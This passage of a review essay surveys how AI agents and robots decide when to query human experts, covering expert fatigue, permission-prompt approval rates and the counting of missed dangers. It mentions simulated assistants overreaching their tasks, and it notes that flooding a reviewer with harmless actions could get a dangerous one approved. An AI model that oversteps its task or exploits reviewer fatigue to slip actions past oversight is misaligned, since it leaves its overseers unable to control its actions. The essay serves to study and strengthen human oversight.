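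| Push a block | 30 | 70 | 3 s | 41 |
| Cylinder on coaster | 35 | 70 | 3.5 s | 36 |
| Block on plate | 50 | 80 | 5 s | 31 |

If the arm starts to go wrong at step 40 of the plate task, the attempt is over before the alarm can sound. FIRE is therefore best at catching attempts that go wrong early and stay wrong, such as when the gripper never lines up with the block, and bad at catching a sudden slip near the end. β also adapts slowly. If conditions deteriorated while β was 50, it would take ten reported misses, with no false alarms in between, to bring β back to 20.

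For these reasons, FIRE suits only tasks in which the robot moves slowly and can stop without harm, as Ablett and colleagues state. A robot arm can hover over a plate while the expert decides what to do. But a car at 100 km/h travels almost 140 metres in five seconds, and stopping it to ask a question may be more dangerous than letting it drive on.

### Learning which situations need the expert

FIRE learns a single threshold for the whole task. If the expert keeps dismissing alarms while the arm approaches the block, the predictor also becomes less sensitive when the arm lifts it. Ablett and colleagues similarly criticize SafeDAgger because its single threshold can be too strict in some situations and too lenient in others.

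The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), which Cai and colleagues published in 2025, tries to learn from the expert *where* help is necessary. The expert watches the first one or two attempts and takes over as he or she sees fit. A neural network then learns a score for each combination of situation and action:

- The expert's own action gets a target of −1, because an expert would not interrupt it.
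- The agent's action in the same situation gets a target of +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a set amount.

The program also passes scores back from later situations to earlier ones, so the agent can call for help before it reaches the place where it would make the mistake. After the first attempts, the agent calls the expert when the score exceeds a threshold.

Under AIM, the expert doesn't need to label an alarm as false. The expert just acts, and if the agent was about to take the same action, training lowers that action's score. This mostly affects similar situations. After 2,000 training steps on a simulated road with traffic cones and a roadblock, the agent was asking for help only near the obstacles. It had stopped asking at the roadblock by 3,000 steps and stopped altogether by 4,000. ThriftyDAgger, which aims for a target rate of requests for help, was still asking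 near both kinds of obstacle.

The expert doesn't set the threshold itself, however. AIM places it so that 5% of the situations in the agent's records score higher, a percentage Cai and colleagues chose. The expert's actions determine which situations rank highest, but the developer still strongly influences how many lead to a call. The agent can call in fewer than 5% of situations if it now stays in ones that rank low among its past situations. It can also use more of the expert's time, because a single call may last for many steps.

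AIM performed well in a driving simulator and in a small grid world where the agent had to find its way through a series of doors. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's time. For HG-DAgger, this included the time the expert spent watching.

| | Driving: success alone | Driving: steps taken by expert | Grid: success alone | Grid: steps taken by expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 61% | 45% | 20% | 12% |
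| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 21% | 42% | 27% |
| AIM | 82% | 24% | 63% | 9% |
| The expert | 84% | – | 78% | – |

In driving, AIM nearly matched its expert. The expert took a slightly larger share of the steps than under ThriftyDAgger, but AIM's requests for help were more useful. When Cai and colleagues trained a new agent only on the corrections AIM had requested, it did about as well as one trained on corrections from an expert who had watched continuously.

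But the "expert" in these tests was another neural network, and during the first attempts it took over whenever a formula showed that the agent's action differed too much from its own. AIM therefore learned to reproduce that formula, which is much easier than learning when a person would become uneasy. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no tests with people. They used a network because experiments with people take a long time and their results vary greatly from trial to trial. That is understandable, but a method that relies on people's reactions has to cope with this variation.

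### When a person replaces the simulated expert

In *How to Guide Your Learner*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) had already tried using a human expert in the same driving simulator. They observe that experts are not always good teachers, so their algorithm, AdapMen, determines when to intervene instead of leaving that to the expert. At every step, it compares the agent's action with the expert's. If the agent's action would reduce the expected total reward by more than a threshold *p*, the expert's action replaces it and goes into the training data.

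They prove that the agent's total shortfall is at most

*pH* + δε*H*²,

where *H* is the number of steps, δ is the share of steps on which the expert intervenes, and ε is how often the agent fails to copy the expert on the stored examples. The *pH* term is the cost of the small errors that the program lets pass. The other term is the cost of imperfect learning, and it shrinks when the expert intervenes less. AdapMen keeps the two terms roughly equal by setting *p* = δε*H*, using the latest measurements.

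Suppose an attempt has 100 steps, each worth at most one point. If the expert intervenes on 10% of steps and the agent gets 5% of the stored examples wrong, the threshold is 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5 points. If those figures later fall to 5% and 2%, the threshold drops to 0.1 points. As the agent improves, the program therefore corrects smaller mistakes. Interventions still became rarer in the driving tests because the agent's mistakes shrank too.

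FIRE does the opposite of AdapMen and becomes more permissive as the agent improves. Both choices make sense, because AdapMen selects the moments that teach the agent most, while FIRE is designed to keep false alarms in proportion to misses. A developer therefore has to decide what the adjustment is for before adjusting the threshold to the agent's skill.

With a trained network as the expert, AdapMen got the best results in the simulator and in five of six Atari games. When Liu and colleagues replaced the network with a human in the driving test, every method did worse. The performance of behavioural cloning fell by 75%, while that of AdapMen fell much less and was the best of all the methods. HG-DAgger, in which the human chose when to intervene, did only slightly better than cloning. The human had tried his best to correct the car, and HG-DAgger used more of his actions than AdapMen did.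 Liu and colleagues conclude that human teaching strategies are unreliable and that an objective criterion is important.

This result is a fair warning to anyone who wants to set thresholds from people's reactions, though one driver in one simulator is thin evidence. The experiment also mixes two human weaknesses, flawed driving and poorly timed interventions. Behavioural cloning involves no decisions about when to step in, so its 75% drop must come from the way the person drove. Only the gap between HG-DAgger and AdapMen is evidence about timing. Kelly and colleagues, who also used human drivers, found a clear advantage for HG-DAgger over cloning. Dismissing an alarm is also easier than spotting danger unaided, which HG-DAgger requires.

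AdapMen's alternative also has a drawback, because the program needs the expert's action at every step to decide whether to use it. A neural network can easily supply those actions, but a human would have to keep steering even while the agent drove, which is the sort of work a failure predictor should spare them.

### Putting a price on a question

The expert's reactions can show that one kind of error is too common relative to the other, but not how many of each to accept. To decide that, someone has to specify how much of a burden each question is. Pathak and Krishna (2026) do this in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* for a robot that has just failed and must either attempt a repair based on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong.

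Their unit is the cost of one retry. A correct repair costs 1 and a question costs 3. A wrong repair costs 10, and the robot then still has to retry, which makes 11. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. After a useless answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. If *q* is the probability that this diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

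acting: *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 11 = 11 − 10*q*

asking: 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10*q*) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5*q*.

Asking and acting have the same expected loss when *q* is about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because the expected loss is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. One that is right 80% of the time should act, with an expected loss of 3.0 instead of 4.8. If the person were always right, the expected loss from asking would be 4 and the threshold would rise to 0.7, so a robot should ask a fallible expert less often than a perfect one.

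The threshold depends strongly on the price of a question.

| Cost of a question | The robot should ask if its diagnosis is right less than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% of the time |
| 3 | 59% of the time |
| 6 | 24% of the time |
| 10 | Never ask |

Pathak and Krishna compared this rule with the choices of six open vision-language models of moderate size. They caused each failure themselves in a simulator, so they knew the right diagnosis. None of the models adjusted properly to the penalty for asking a question. Three asked every time or almost every time, whether the penalty was 1 or 10. Llama 3.2 asked in fewer than 30% of cases even when the penalty was low and it should have asked every time. The models' stated confidence was no help either. On failed grasps, Qwen2.5-VL always gave its confidence as 50 out of 100, and Cosmos-Reason2 always gave 100, even when it answered that nobody could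 determine the cause.

When the models did ask, one answer raised the share of correct diagnoses to between 70% and 81% for the four models with enough data, about as reliable as the person answering. Without help, these models did no better than always guessing the most common cause. But the answers came from a script that used the same words as the robot's list of possible causes. When the answers only implied the cause, as in a remark that the object kept sliding out of the fingers, two of the four models did much worse, with Qwen2.5-VL falling from 79% to 54%. A yes-or-no reaction like the one in FIRE avoids this problem but gives the robot much less information.

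Some questions were also unnecessary. A simple classifier could identify the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time from the forces at the robot's wrist and gripper, while the best image classifier was right only 55% of the time. When Pathak and Krishna gave the models the force readings as ten lines of text, four of the six diagnosed failed grasps better than chance. With a penalty of 0.5 for reading the sensors and 6 or more for asking a question, four of the six did best by reading the sensors first. Raising or lowering the threshold would not have shown that the robot already had this information.

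The tests used only 35 or 36 failures of each type and no frontier models, so the figures for particular models matter less than the method. That method depends on knowing how often the robot's diagnoses are right. Pathak and Krishna suggest that developers measure this by staging failures before the robot goes into service, and again whenever the model, the surroundings or the costs change. For an agent that is still learning, that could mean after every round of training, whereas FIRE makes its adjustments from supervision that happens anyway.

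Stating a penalty for each question does set the level that FIRE's ratio leaves open. But the expert's reactions were supposed to make such a number unnecessary, and it may change during a shift. Pathak and Krishna's calculation uses a penalty of 3 per question and assumes the answer is right 80% of the time, however many questions the person has already answered that day.

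## Does an expert who is asked more often catch less?

Pathak and Krishna's calculation, KnowNo, and the theorems of Plaut and colleagues all assume that the expert answers the last question of the day as well as the first. That is, they assume that the expert's catch rate (the share of dangerous situations the expert recognises when asked about them) does not fall during the day.

If the catch rate stays the same however often the agent asks, another query can only reduce end-to-end misses. A developer who wants to eliminate or cap misses then has to worry only about the expert's time. But if the catch rate falls as queries increase, each new query makes the expert slightly worse at answering the others, and a more sensitive predictor can let more danger through. A workload cap would then make the agent safer as well as save the expert's time. Thresholds set by the expert's reactions would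 also become less reliable.

### Ten thousand actions and an expert who makes mistakes

In the earlier example, 50 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, and the expert recognised every one they were asked about. Suppose instead that the expert recognises 95% of the dangerous actions they are asked about when answering 239 queries, but only 70% when answering 2,038.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
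|---|---|---|
| Queries | 2,038 | 239 |
| Dangerous actions the predictor does not flag | 2 | 10 |
| Dangerous actions put to the expert | 48 | 40 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 95% |
| Dangerous actions the expert overlooks | 14.4 | 2 |
| End-to-end misses | 16.4 | 12 |

The low threshold was safer with a perfect expert, but the high one is safer with an expert who catches less when asked more often. The low threshold sends the expert eight more dangerous actions, of which they catch 5.6. But of the other 40 dangerous actions, the busier expert misses ten that they would have caught at the high threshold.

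In this example, the low threshold produces fewer end-to-end misses only if the expert's catch rate stays above about 79%, which allows a drop of nearly 16 percentage points. A low catch rate alone does not make the low threshold worse. If the catch rate were 50% at both thresholds, the low one would still have fewer misses, 26 against 30.

The rule for when to ask also changes, because a query prevents harm only if the action is dangerous and the expert notices. If *c* is the catch rate, the agent should ask when

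*p* > (cost of a query) / (*c* × cost of a miss).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a query, the cutoff for asking rises from 2% for a perfect expert to 2.9% for one who catches 70% of failures and 20% for one who catches 10%. These cutoffs are still too low, because they leave out how asking affects the expert's later answers. With the same penalties, the low threshold now has a total penalty of 2,858, compared with 2,500 for never asking and 839 for the high threshold.

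### Four reasons to overlook a danger

The 70% and 95% figures are invented. Whether real experts decline like this depends on the cause, and people use "fatigue" for at least four problems: a long watch, rare danger, frequent false alarms and high volume.

Psychologists call the loss of attention during a long watch the vigilance decrement. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of language models that borrows the idea, describes the decline in humans as well documented and notes that the same research finds people are more likely to miss a signal when it is rare. This is often called the prevalence effect. Breaks should help with a long watch, but a well-rested expert can still overlook something that almost never happens.

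A small experiment suggests that people relax quickly when nothing goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each and a coding agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a hidden fault that passed the checks in two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants resolved 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%.

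Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and some faults were much easier to find than others, although the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. Participants were also no better overall at finding hidden faults after a visible failure than before one, so any extra care seems to have worn off quickly.

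The same experiment also provides evidence that experts don't simply catch less as their workload grows. Participants resolved 28% of hidden faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the last three tasks, which may have made them more careful, and practice may also have helped. An expert who learns about their mistakes may improve for a while. Without that feedback, they may not notice the mistakes, since participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the hidden faults they failed to resolve.

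Alarm fatigue has a different cause. Hospital monitors sound so often for no good reason that staff stop responding to them. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms were false and intensive care units averaged 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. In the 10,000-action example, 83% of queries are false alarms at the high threshold and 98% at the low one, so even the high threshold's rate is close to the hospital range.

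In one survey covered by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration has reported 566 alarm-related patient deaths. These figures show that the problem is serious, but they don't measure the share of real emergencies that nurses overlooked.

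When an expert sees only the queries, a high share of false alarms means that few of the queries involve real danger. This same condition can make the expert miss danger in two ways, which need different remedies. The expert may look at a query but overlook the danger because they don't expect it, or may not look at all because they distrust the alarm.

The number of queries could matter even if many of them concerned real danger. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI coding agents over about seven months of 2025. A pull request is a proposed code change that someone reviews before it is added to a project. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between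 the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last.

Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over much of the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The rise also followed each reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar date, which is hard to explain if the agents were simply improving. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the evidence best, partly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on. The researchers did not measure code quality, so the study shows that reviewers' behaviour changed, but not whether their catch rate fell.

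Fewer queries reduce the problems caused by query volume and false alarms, but they don't give the expert a rest if the expert still has to watch the agent. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves people with the hardest work, watching for the unexpected, while eroding the skill they need for it. In Hoque and colleagues' experiment, participants could play cards between calls because the robots stood still until help came. A driver who must be ready to take the wheel gets no break, even if the car never asks for help.

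### One planted command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger test. In manual mode, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user's permission before it acts. Each prompt is a query, and most concern safe, routine commands.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the program replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command never ran anything dangerous.

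Only 143 testers refused the dangerous commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not change with session length.

Supporters of a workload cap would predict a fall in catch rate like this one, from 17% to 5%. Under the cost rule, if a miss is 50 times as bad as a query, a tester who catches 17% is worth asking when the probability of danger exceeds 12%. For a tester who catches 5%, the probability has to exceed 40%, and few permission prompts can be anywhere near that dangerous.

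But the fall in the catch rate explains only a small part of the misses. If the rate had stayed at 17% throughout, the testers would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, which would have reduced the 910 misses by 36, or 4%. Even the testers who saw the command early missed it about 83% of the time. Some of them may already have been tired or used to approving prompts, but a rest between prompts is unlikely to raise a 17% catch rate to a level a safety engineer would accept.

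The study also can't show that the number of prompts caused the decline. Testers who had answered more than 50 prompts had also worked longer and seen a longer run of harmless commands. Anthropic does not report whether the program timed the planted command at random. If the timing depended on elapsed time instead of the number of prompts, testers who clicked through quickly would have answered more prompts before the command appeared, and they may have been careless from the start.

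There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% applies elsewhere. Anthropic published it when it made its automatic reviewer the default, so the company had an interest in a poor result for humans. The testers were working on other people's code in a test environment, so they had little to lose if a command destroyed something. A developer with a production database might read more carefully. But real users approve 97% of permission prompts, which doesn't suggest that they examine each one closely. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, so they are willing to refuse when a query looks worth reading.

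Uninformative approval prompts may account for some of the misses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents treat users' files, found that these prompts often show a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Asking less often would do little to help an expert who can't tell from a query what the agent is about to do.

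### What happened when people had fewer queries

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an experiment that comes closer to varying the number of queries. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and seven of them went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

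One group approved or refused all 18 actions. A second group decided on only ten, including all seven that overstepped, because a language model had already allowed eight of the harmless ones. If extra queries reduce attention, the second group should have done better.

| | Asked about all 18 actions | Asked about 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 |
| Share of queries about overreach | 39% | 70% |
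| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |

The group that received more queries blocked slightly more. Yan did not test this difference, and it may well be due to chance, since published comparisons between groups of this size have margins of about 12 percentage points. Still, there is no sign that the eight extra harmless queries made people less careful.

A third group first wrote rules telling the assistant to allow, ask about or never take certain kinds of action. They mostly chose "ask" and then answered 10.9 queries on average. They blocked only 40% of the overreach, counting actions that their rules stopped automatically. When the assistant asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Some of this gap may arise because "never" rules stopped actions that participants would otherwise have refused when asked.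 Still, Yan's result is a reason not to assume that people take more care over each query when there are fewer.

The session took about 11 minutes, so the experiment can't show what happens over a shift. Overreach was also common and mild. Nearly nine in ten participants in the first group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. This is a less clear mistake than an expert approving a robot's dangerous movement, since many participants may have been glad to have the call made.

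### Experts who stop reviewing

In these experiments, participants had to answer every query. At work, a person who gets too many can often switch them off, and then catches no failures in the actions that go unreviewed. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

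*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports, 80 of which involved automatically approved actions. Some users had turned off approval prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. These reports don't show how often turning off the prompts leads to harm, because the number of trouble-free sessions is unknown.

Some developers keep approval prompts on but barely read them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so lack of awareness doesn't seem to explain it. Most said agents had lightened their workload, but many found supervising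 them mentally demanding.

These habits are a particular problem for systems that learn from the expert's reactions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. A system that treats them as a preference would ask the expert even less often. FIRE has the same weakness. A developer could test for it by occasionally staging a danger and checking whether the expert still objects.

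### Sending fewer cases to a tired expert

If the expert's decline were predictable, a program could plan for it. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that does this for image classification. For each image, the program either answers or passes the image to a human. Earlier methods of this kind, known as learning to defer, assume that the human is equally accurate all day.

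FALCON assumes that accuracy rises while the expert warms up and falls later. Let *n* be the number of cases the expert has already handled. Up to a peak at *n*₁ cases,

accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (*n* / *n*₁)².

After that,

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *n*₂))),

where *n*₂ is the middle of the decline and *k* sets its steepness. One of the paper's illustrative curves starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and has a floor of 70%. In a session of 100 images, it gives these values:

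| Cases already handled | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 5 | 100% |
| 20 | 96% |
| 40 | 83% |
| 60 | 73% |
| 100 | 70% |

FALCON uses reinforcement learning to decide which images to pass to the expert. It receives each image and the number of cases the expert has already handled, and it earns a reward for every correct final answer. The developer sets a lower and an upper limit on the share of images that go to the expert, and training adds a penalty that grows while that share is outside the limits. FALCON can therefore save the expert for hard images. Late in a session, it may answer a hard image itself because the tired expert would probably do no better.

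Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on everyday photographs, pictures labelled by emotion, and microscope images of colon tissue and mouse bone. For any given share of images handled by the program alone, FALCON was more accurate than four earlier methods. It also worked on fatigue patterns that were not in its training. These results show that planning for fatigue helps if experts tire roughly as the curve assumes, but they can't show whether real experts tire that way, because the experts in the tests were simulated.

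Several of FALCON's assumptions also fit poorly with supervising a learning agent. It assumes that experts are tired only by the cases passed to them, which is false if they have to watch the agent in between. It also assumes that they don't recover during a session but start the next one fresh. Every wrong label counts equally, so a rare catastrophe counts the same as a common slip. Finally, each case must be decided by either the program or the tired expert. When a robot's supervisor is late in a shift, stopping the robot or calling a fresh colleague could be much safer than either.

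An earlier method, DeCCaF, could at least choose among colleagues. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, designed it for teams that review possible fraud. It has three parts:

- A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent.
- A second model estimates each analyst's chance of judging that case correctly.
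- A planning program assigns a whole batch of cases so as to make the expected number of correct decisions as high as possible, within each analyst's limit.

The program has to plan the batch as a whole because the best analyst can't take every case. Suppose Ana would be right 95% of the time on each of two cases, while Ben would be right 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. If Ana can take only one, she should take the second, because the expected number of correct decisions is then 1.85, compared with 1.55 if she takes the first.

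DeCCaF also weights some errors more heavily than others during training. In the main setting, missing a fraud counted about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest applicant. In tests with synthetic bank-account applications and teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the weighted total of errors by 8.4% on average.

DeCCaF takes each analyst's case limit as an input. It assumes an analyst is equally likely to make an error on a case whether it comes first or last in the batch, so it can't be used to check whether the limit is too high. Two years later, FALCON added a decline in accuracy as the expert's workload grows, but it handled only one expert at a time. A supervisor of many robots would want a system that models this decline and handles several experts, along with a measured fatigue curve for the people on shift.

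### The simulation in which asking less was safer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies these ideas to approving a coding agent's actions. Its simulation uses 125 actions that Turan labelled by hand, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Simple rules and a language model give each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and actions that score at or above a threshold go to a reviewer.

The simulated reviewer catches every danger up to a certain number of reviews, called its capacity. After that, the chance of catching a danger falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have a 60% chance at the 45th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards. Turan tried every threshold with three capacities.

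| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, reviewing every action was less safe than reviewing about two-thirds of them. But this result follows from Turan's fatigue curve, which the paper states is an assumption. A reviewer who lost two points for every 50 extra reviews, instead of for each one, would barely tire within 125 actions, and sending everything to that reviewer would be the safest policy or close to it. The simulation shows that extra queries can be harmful if reviewers decline steeply enough, but it gives no evidence of how steeply people decline.

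The figures of 64% and 72% also shouldn't guide anyone's choice of threshold. Turan counted 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, or about two in three. Only one in 200 is dangerous in the 10,000-action example, and a reviewer who saw two-thirds of those actions would have to answer more than 6,000 queries. The table is more useful for comparing remedies. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, choosing the best threshold instead of reviewing everything reduced the share of dangerous actions that passed by 15 percentage points. Doubling the capacity to 50 and choosing the threshold again reduced it by another 20. A second reviewer may therefore help more than a better threshold. If the assumed decline is right, someone could also get a dangerous action approved by first flooding the reviewer with harmless ones.

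An expert's catch rate is only meaningful if people agree on which actions are dangerous. In another of Turan's measurements, three versions of a language model, told to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, labelled the same actions and agreed only moderately. The pragmatic one called 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45. Human reviewers may agree more or less than these imitations did.

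### An experiment that would settle it

Turan proposes fitting the curve to real reviewers. Identifying a cause from that curve would require an experiment that varies the number of queries separately from the share that concern danger. Four groups of experts could each work a full shift on the kind of agent they normally supervise, with staged dangers that everyone agrees should be stopped. The shares below are roughly those at the two thresholds in the 10,000-action example.

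| | One query in 6 concerns danger | One query in 40 concerns danger |
|---|---|---|
| 40 queries per shift | Group A | Group B |
| 400 queries per shift | Group C | Group D |

The experimenters would assign people to groups at random and place the staged dangers at random moments. A lower catch rate in C than in A, or in D than in B, would show the effect of volume. A lower rate in B than in A would show the effect of rare danger and frequent false alarms. Between queries, half of each group should be free to do other things while the other half watches the agent.

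The experimenters would need only about 65 people in each group to distinguish a catch rate of 95% from one of 79%, the rate at which the order reverses in the example, if they count one staged danger per person. They would need more people to detect a smaller fall or to compare the two halves of each group.

Developers could also use the result to decide what to change. If volume is the problem, more experts could share the queries at the same threshold. If danger is too rare among the queries, dividing them among more people won't help, because each person will see the same share of false alarms. The developer would need a better predictor, a higher threshold or regular staged dangers to keep people alert. If the catch rate falls mainly among people who have to keep watching, reducing queries will make little difference, and the developer will have to shorten shifts.

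## Can misses be counted while the agent keeps learning?

A program can count its own queries, so a developer who caps the expert's workload can check at any time whether the cap holds. The other approaches depend on counting misses. A developer can't enforce a 5% cap on misses, a penalty for each miss, or a rule against any misses without knowing how many dangerous actions went unflagged.

Misses are easy to count in recordings of a finished agent, because someone can take the time to label every failure. Counting them is much harder while the agent is working and still learning. When the predictor doesn't flag an action, usually nobody checks it, so a miss may go unrecorded. The expert's corrections also keep changing the agent, so last week's miss rate may no longer apply.

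### Who sees a miss?

In the example of 10,000 actions, the high threshold led to 239 queries. The expert found that 199 were false alarms and 40 involved real danger. The ten misses are somewhere among the 9,761 actions that nobody reviewed. Feedback that covers only the queried actions is called one-sided feedback.

Some misses are easy to notice afterward. A dropped cup is still on the floor when the attempt ends, but a wrongly deleted file may go unnoticed until somebody needs it. The number of dangers caught can't replace a count of misses, because if it falls from 40 to 20, the agent may have become safer or the predictor may have become worse.

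One-sided feedback is especially harmful to a rule that loosens after false alarms and tightens after misses. Under FIRE, reports of misses stop once the expert no longer watches between alarms, so β, the number of consecutive low outputs needed to sound an alarm, can only rise. Starting from 20, it reaches 81 after 61 dismissed alarms. An attempt at FIRE's plate task lasts 80 steps, so the alarm can then never sound. β would rise more slowly as false alarms became rarer, but nothing would lower it. Eventually no new errors would be recorded, and anyone who looked only at the record would conclude that the predictor had become perfect.

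Conformal calibration has the same weakness if the developer updates it with failures found through queries. The expert sees a failure only if it scores at or above the current threshold. The new threshold is one of these failures' scores, so it can't fall, even if half of all recent failures scored below the current threshold.

### The price of random checks

The obvious remedy is for the expert to check a random sample of unflagged actions. If a share *r* of the unflagged actions is dangerous, the chance of finding none in *n* checks is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Once that chance falls below 5%, finding none lets the developer rule out that share with 95% confidence.

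| Share of dangerous actions to rule out | Checks needed, with nothing found |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Showing that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged actions are dangerous therefore takes about 3,000 checks, more than 12 times the 239 queries at the high threshold. Even that result would support only a weak claim, because 0.1% of the unflagged actions at the high threshold is about ten actions, a miss rate of 20%.

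Confirming a 5% cap at the low threshold would take about 9,400 checks that find no missed danger, but that threshold leaves only 7,962 actions unflagged. The low threshold does meet the cap, with a miss rate of 4%, but in a longer run at the same rates it would pass this test only about 9% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the expert recognises every danger. An expert who recognises 70% of dangers would need about 4,300 checks instead of 3,000, and nearly all of them would be tedious checks of harmless actions.

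Current review capacity is far below this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, of which about 50 go to a human. If reviewers checked 50 random unflagged transcripts a week instead, 3,000 checks would take more than a year. Anthropic would probably have replaced the agent by then, and the count would have to start again.

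A system can also skip the prediction and rely on random checks alone. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses this as a baseline. To keep errors within 5%, the expert checks each decision with a probability of 95%. This works however the errors are distributed, but it saves the expert only one check in 20 on average.

The program can check actions that scored just below the threshold more often than the rest. Suppose it checks one in ten of those and one in 100 of the others. Each miss found in the first group then stands for ten misses, and each one found in the second stands for 100. The estimate is right on average, and it is more precise than one from the same number of uniform checks if most misses score close to the threshold.

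Developers can also stage dangerous situations, as Pathak and Krishna suggest for measuring a robot's diagnoses. If the predictor flags all 59 of 59 staged dangers, its miss rate on dangers of that kind is below 5% with 95% confidence. This takes much less work than 9,400 random checks, but it covers only the dangers the developer thought to stage.

### When danger looks the same as safety

Some dangers are hard to stage because nobody knows that the agent can't recognise them. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, it can't tell an ambulance from a big white car, so it drives on instead of pulling over.

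They call such situations blind spots, which they define as regions where an agent makes unexpected errors because its training environment doesn't match the real world. They focus on cases where the agent lacks the features to distinguish two situations. A predictor that uses only the agent's own observations must then give both situations the same score, so any threshold flags both or neither. A score based on uncertainty can also mislead, because the agent can be highly confident in its mistake.

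Correcting the agent's policy doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that learns to pull over for the ambulance will also pull over for every big white car. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore train a separate model to predict where blind spots are likely. The training data comes from an expert who either corrects the agent's actions or demonstrates the task. Driving on is right for the car and wrong for the ambulance, so the same observation may get contradictory labels. To handle this, the program estimates how noisy the labels are before combining them. It also gives extra weight to the rare dangerous examples.

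In two simple games, this model predicted blind spots better than the baseline methods did, and the agent could use the predictions to decide when to ask for help. Corrections were informative because the expert was judging the agent's own actions. Demonstrations sometimes left out important errors that the agent would make.

The method assumes that blind spots are linked to something the agent can observe, such as a vehicle's size or colour. Even when that is true, finding them may take many queries. If one big white vehicle in 200 is an ambulance, the agent has to ask about all 200 to catch it. An expert who could dismiss alarms would dismiss 199 of them, and FIRE's rule would then make the predictor less sensitive.

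Someone also has to see the agent drive past an ambulance before the model can learn from it. Checks concentrated just below the threshold are unlikely to find such a case, because an agent that detects nothing unusual will often give it a very low score. The Road Runner Blocker's late failure was similar, since the agent died in a position the Blocker had not learned to recognise as dangerous.

### Corrections change which failures remain

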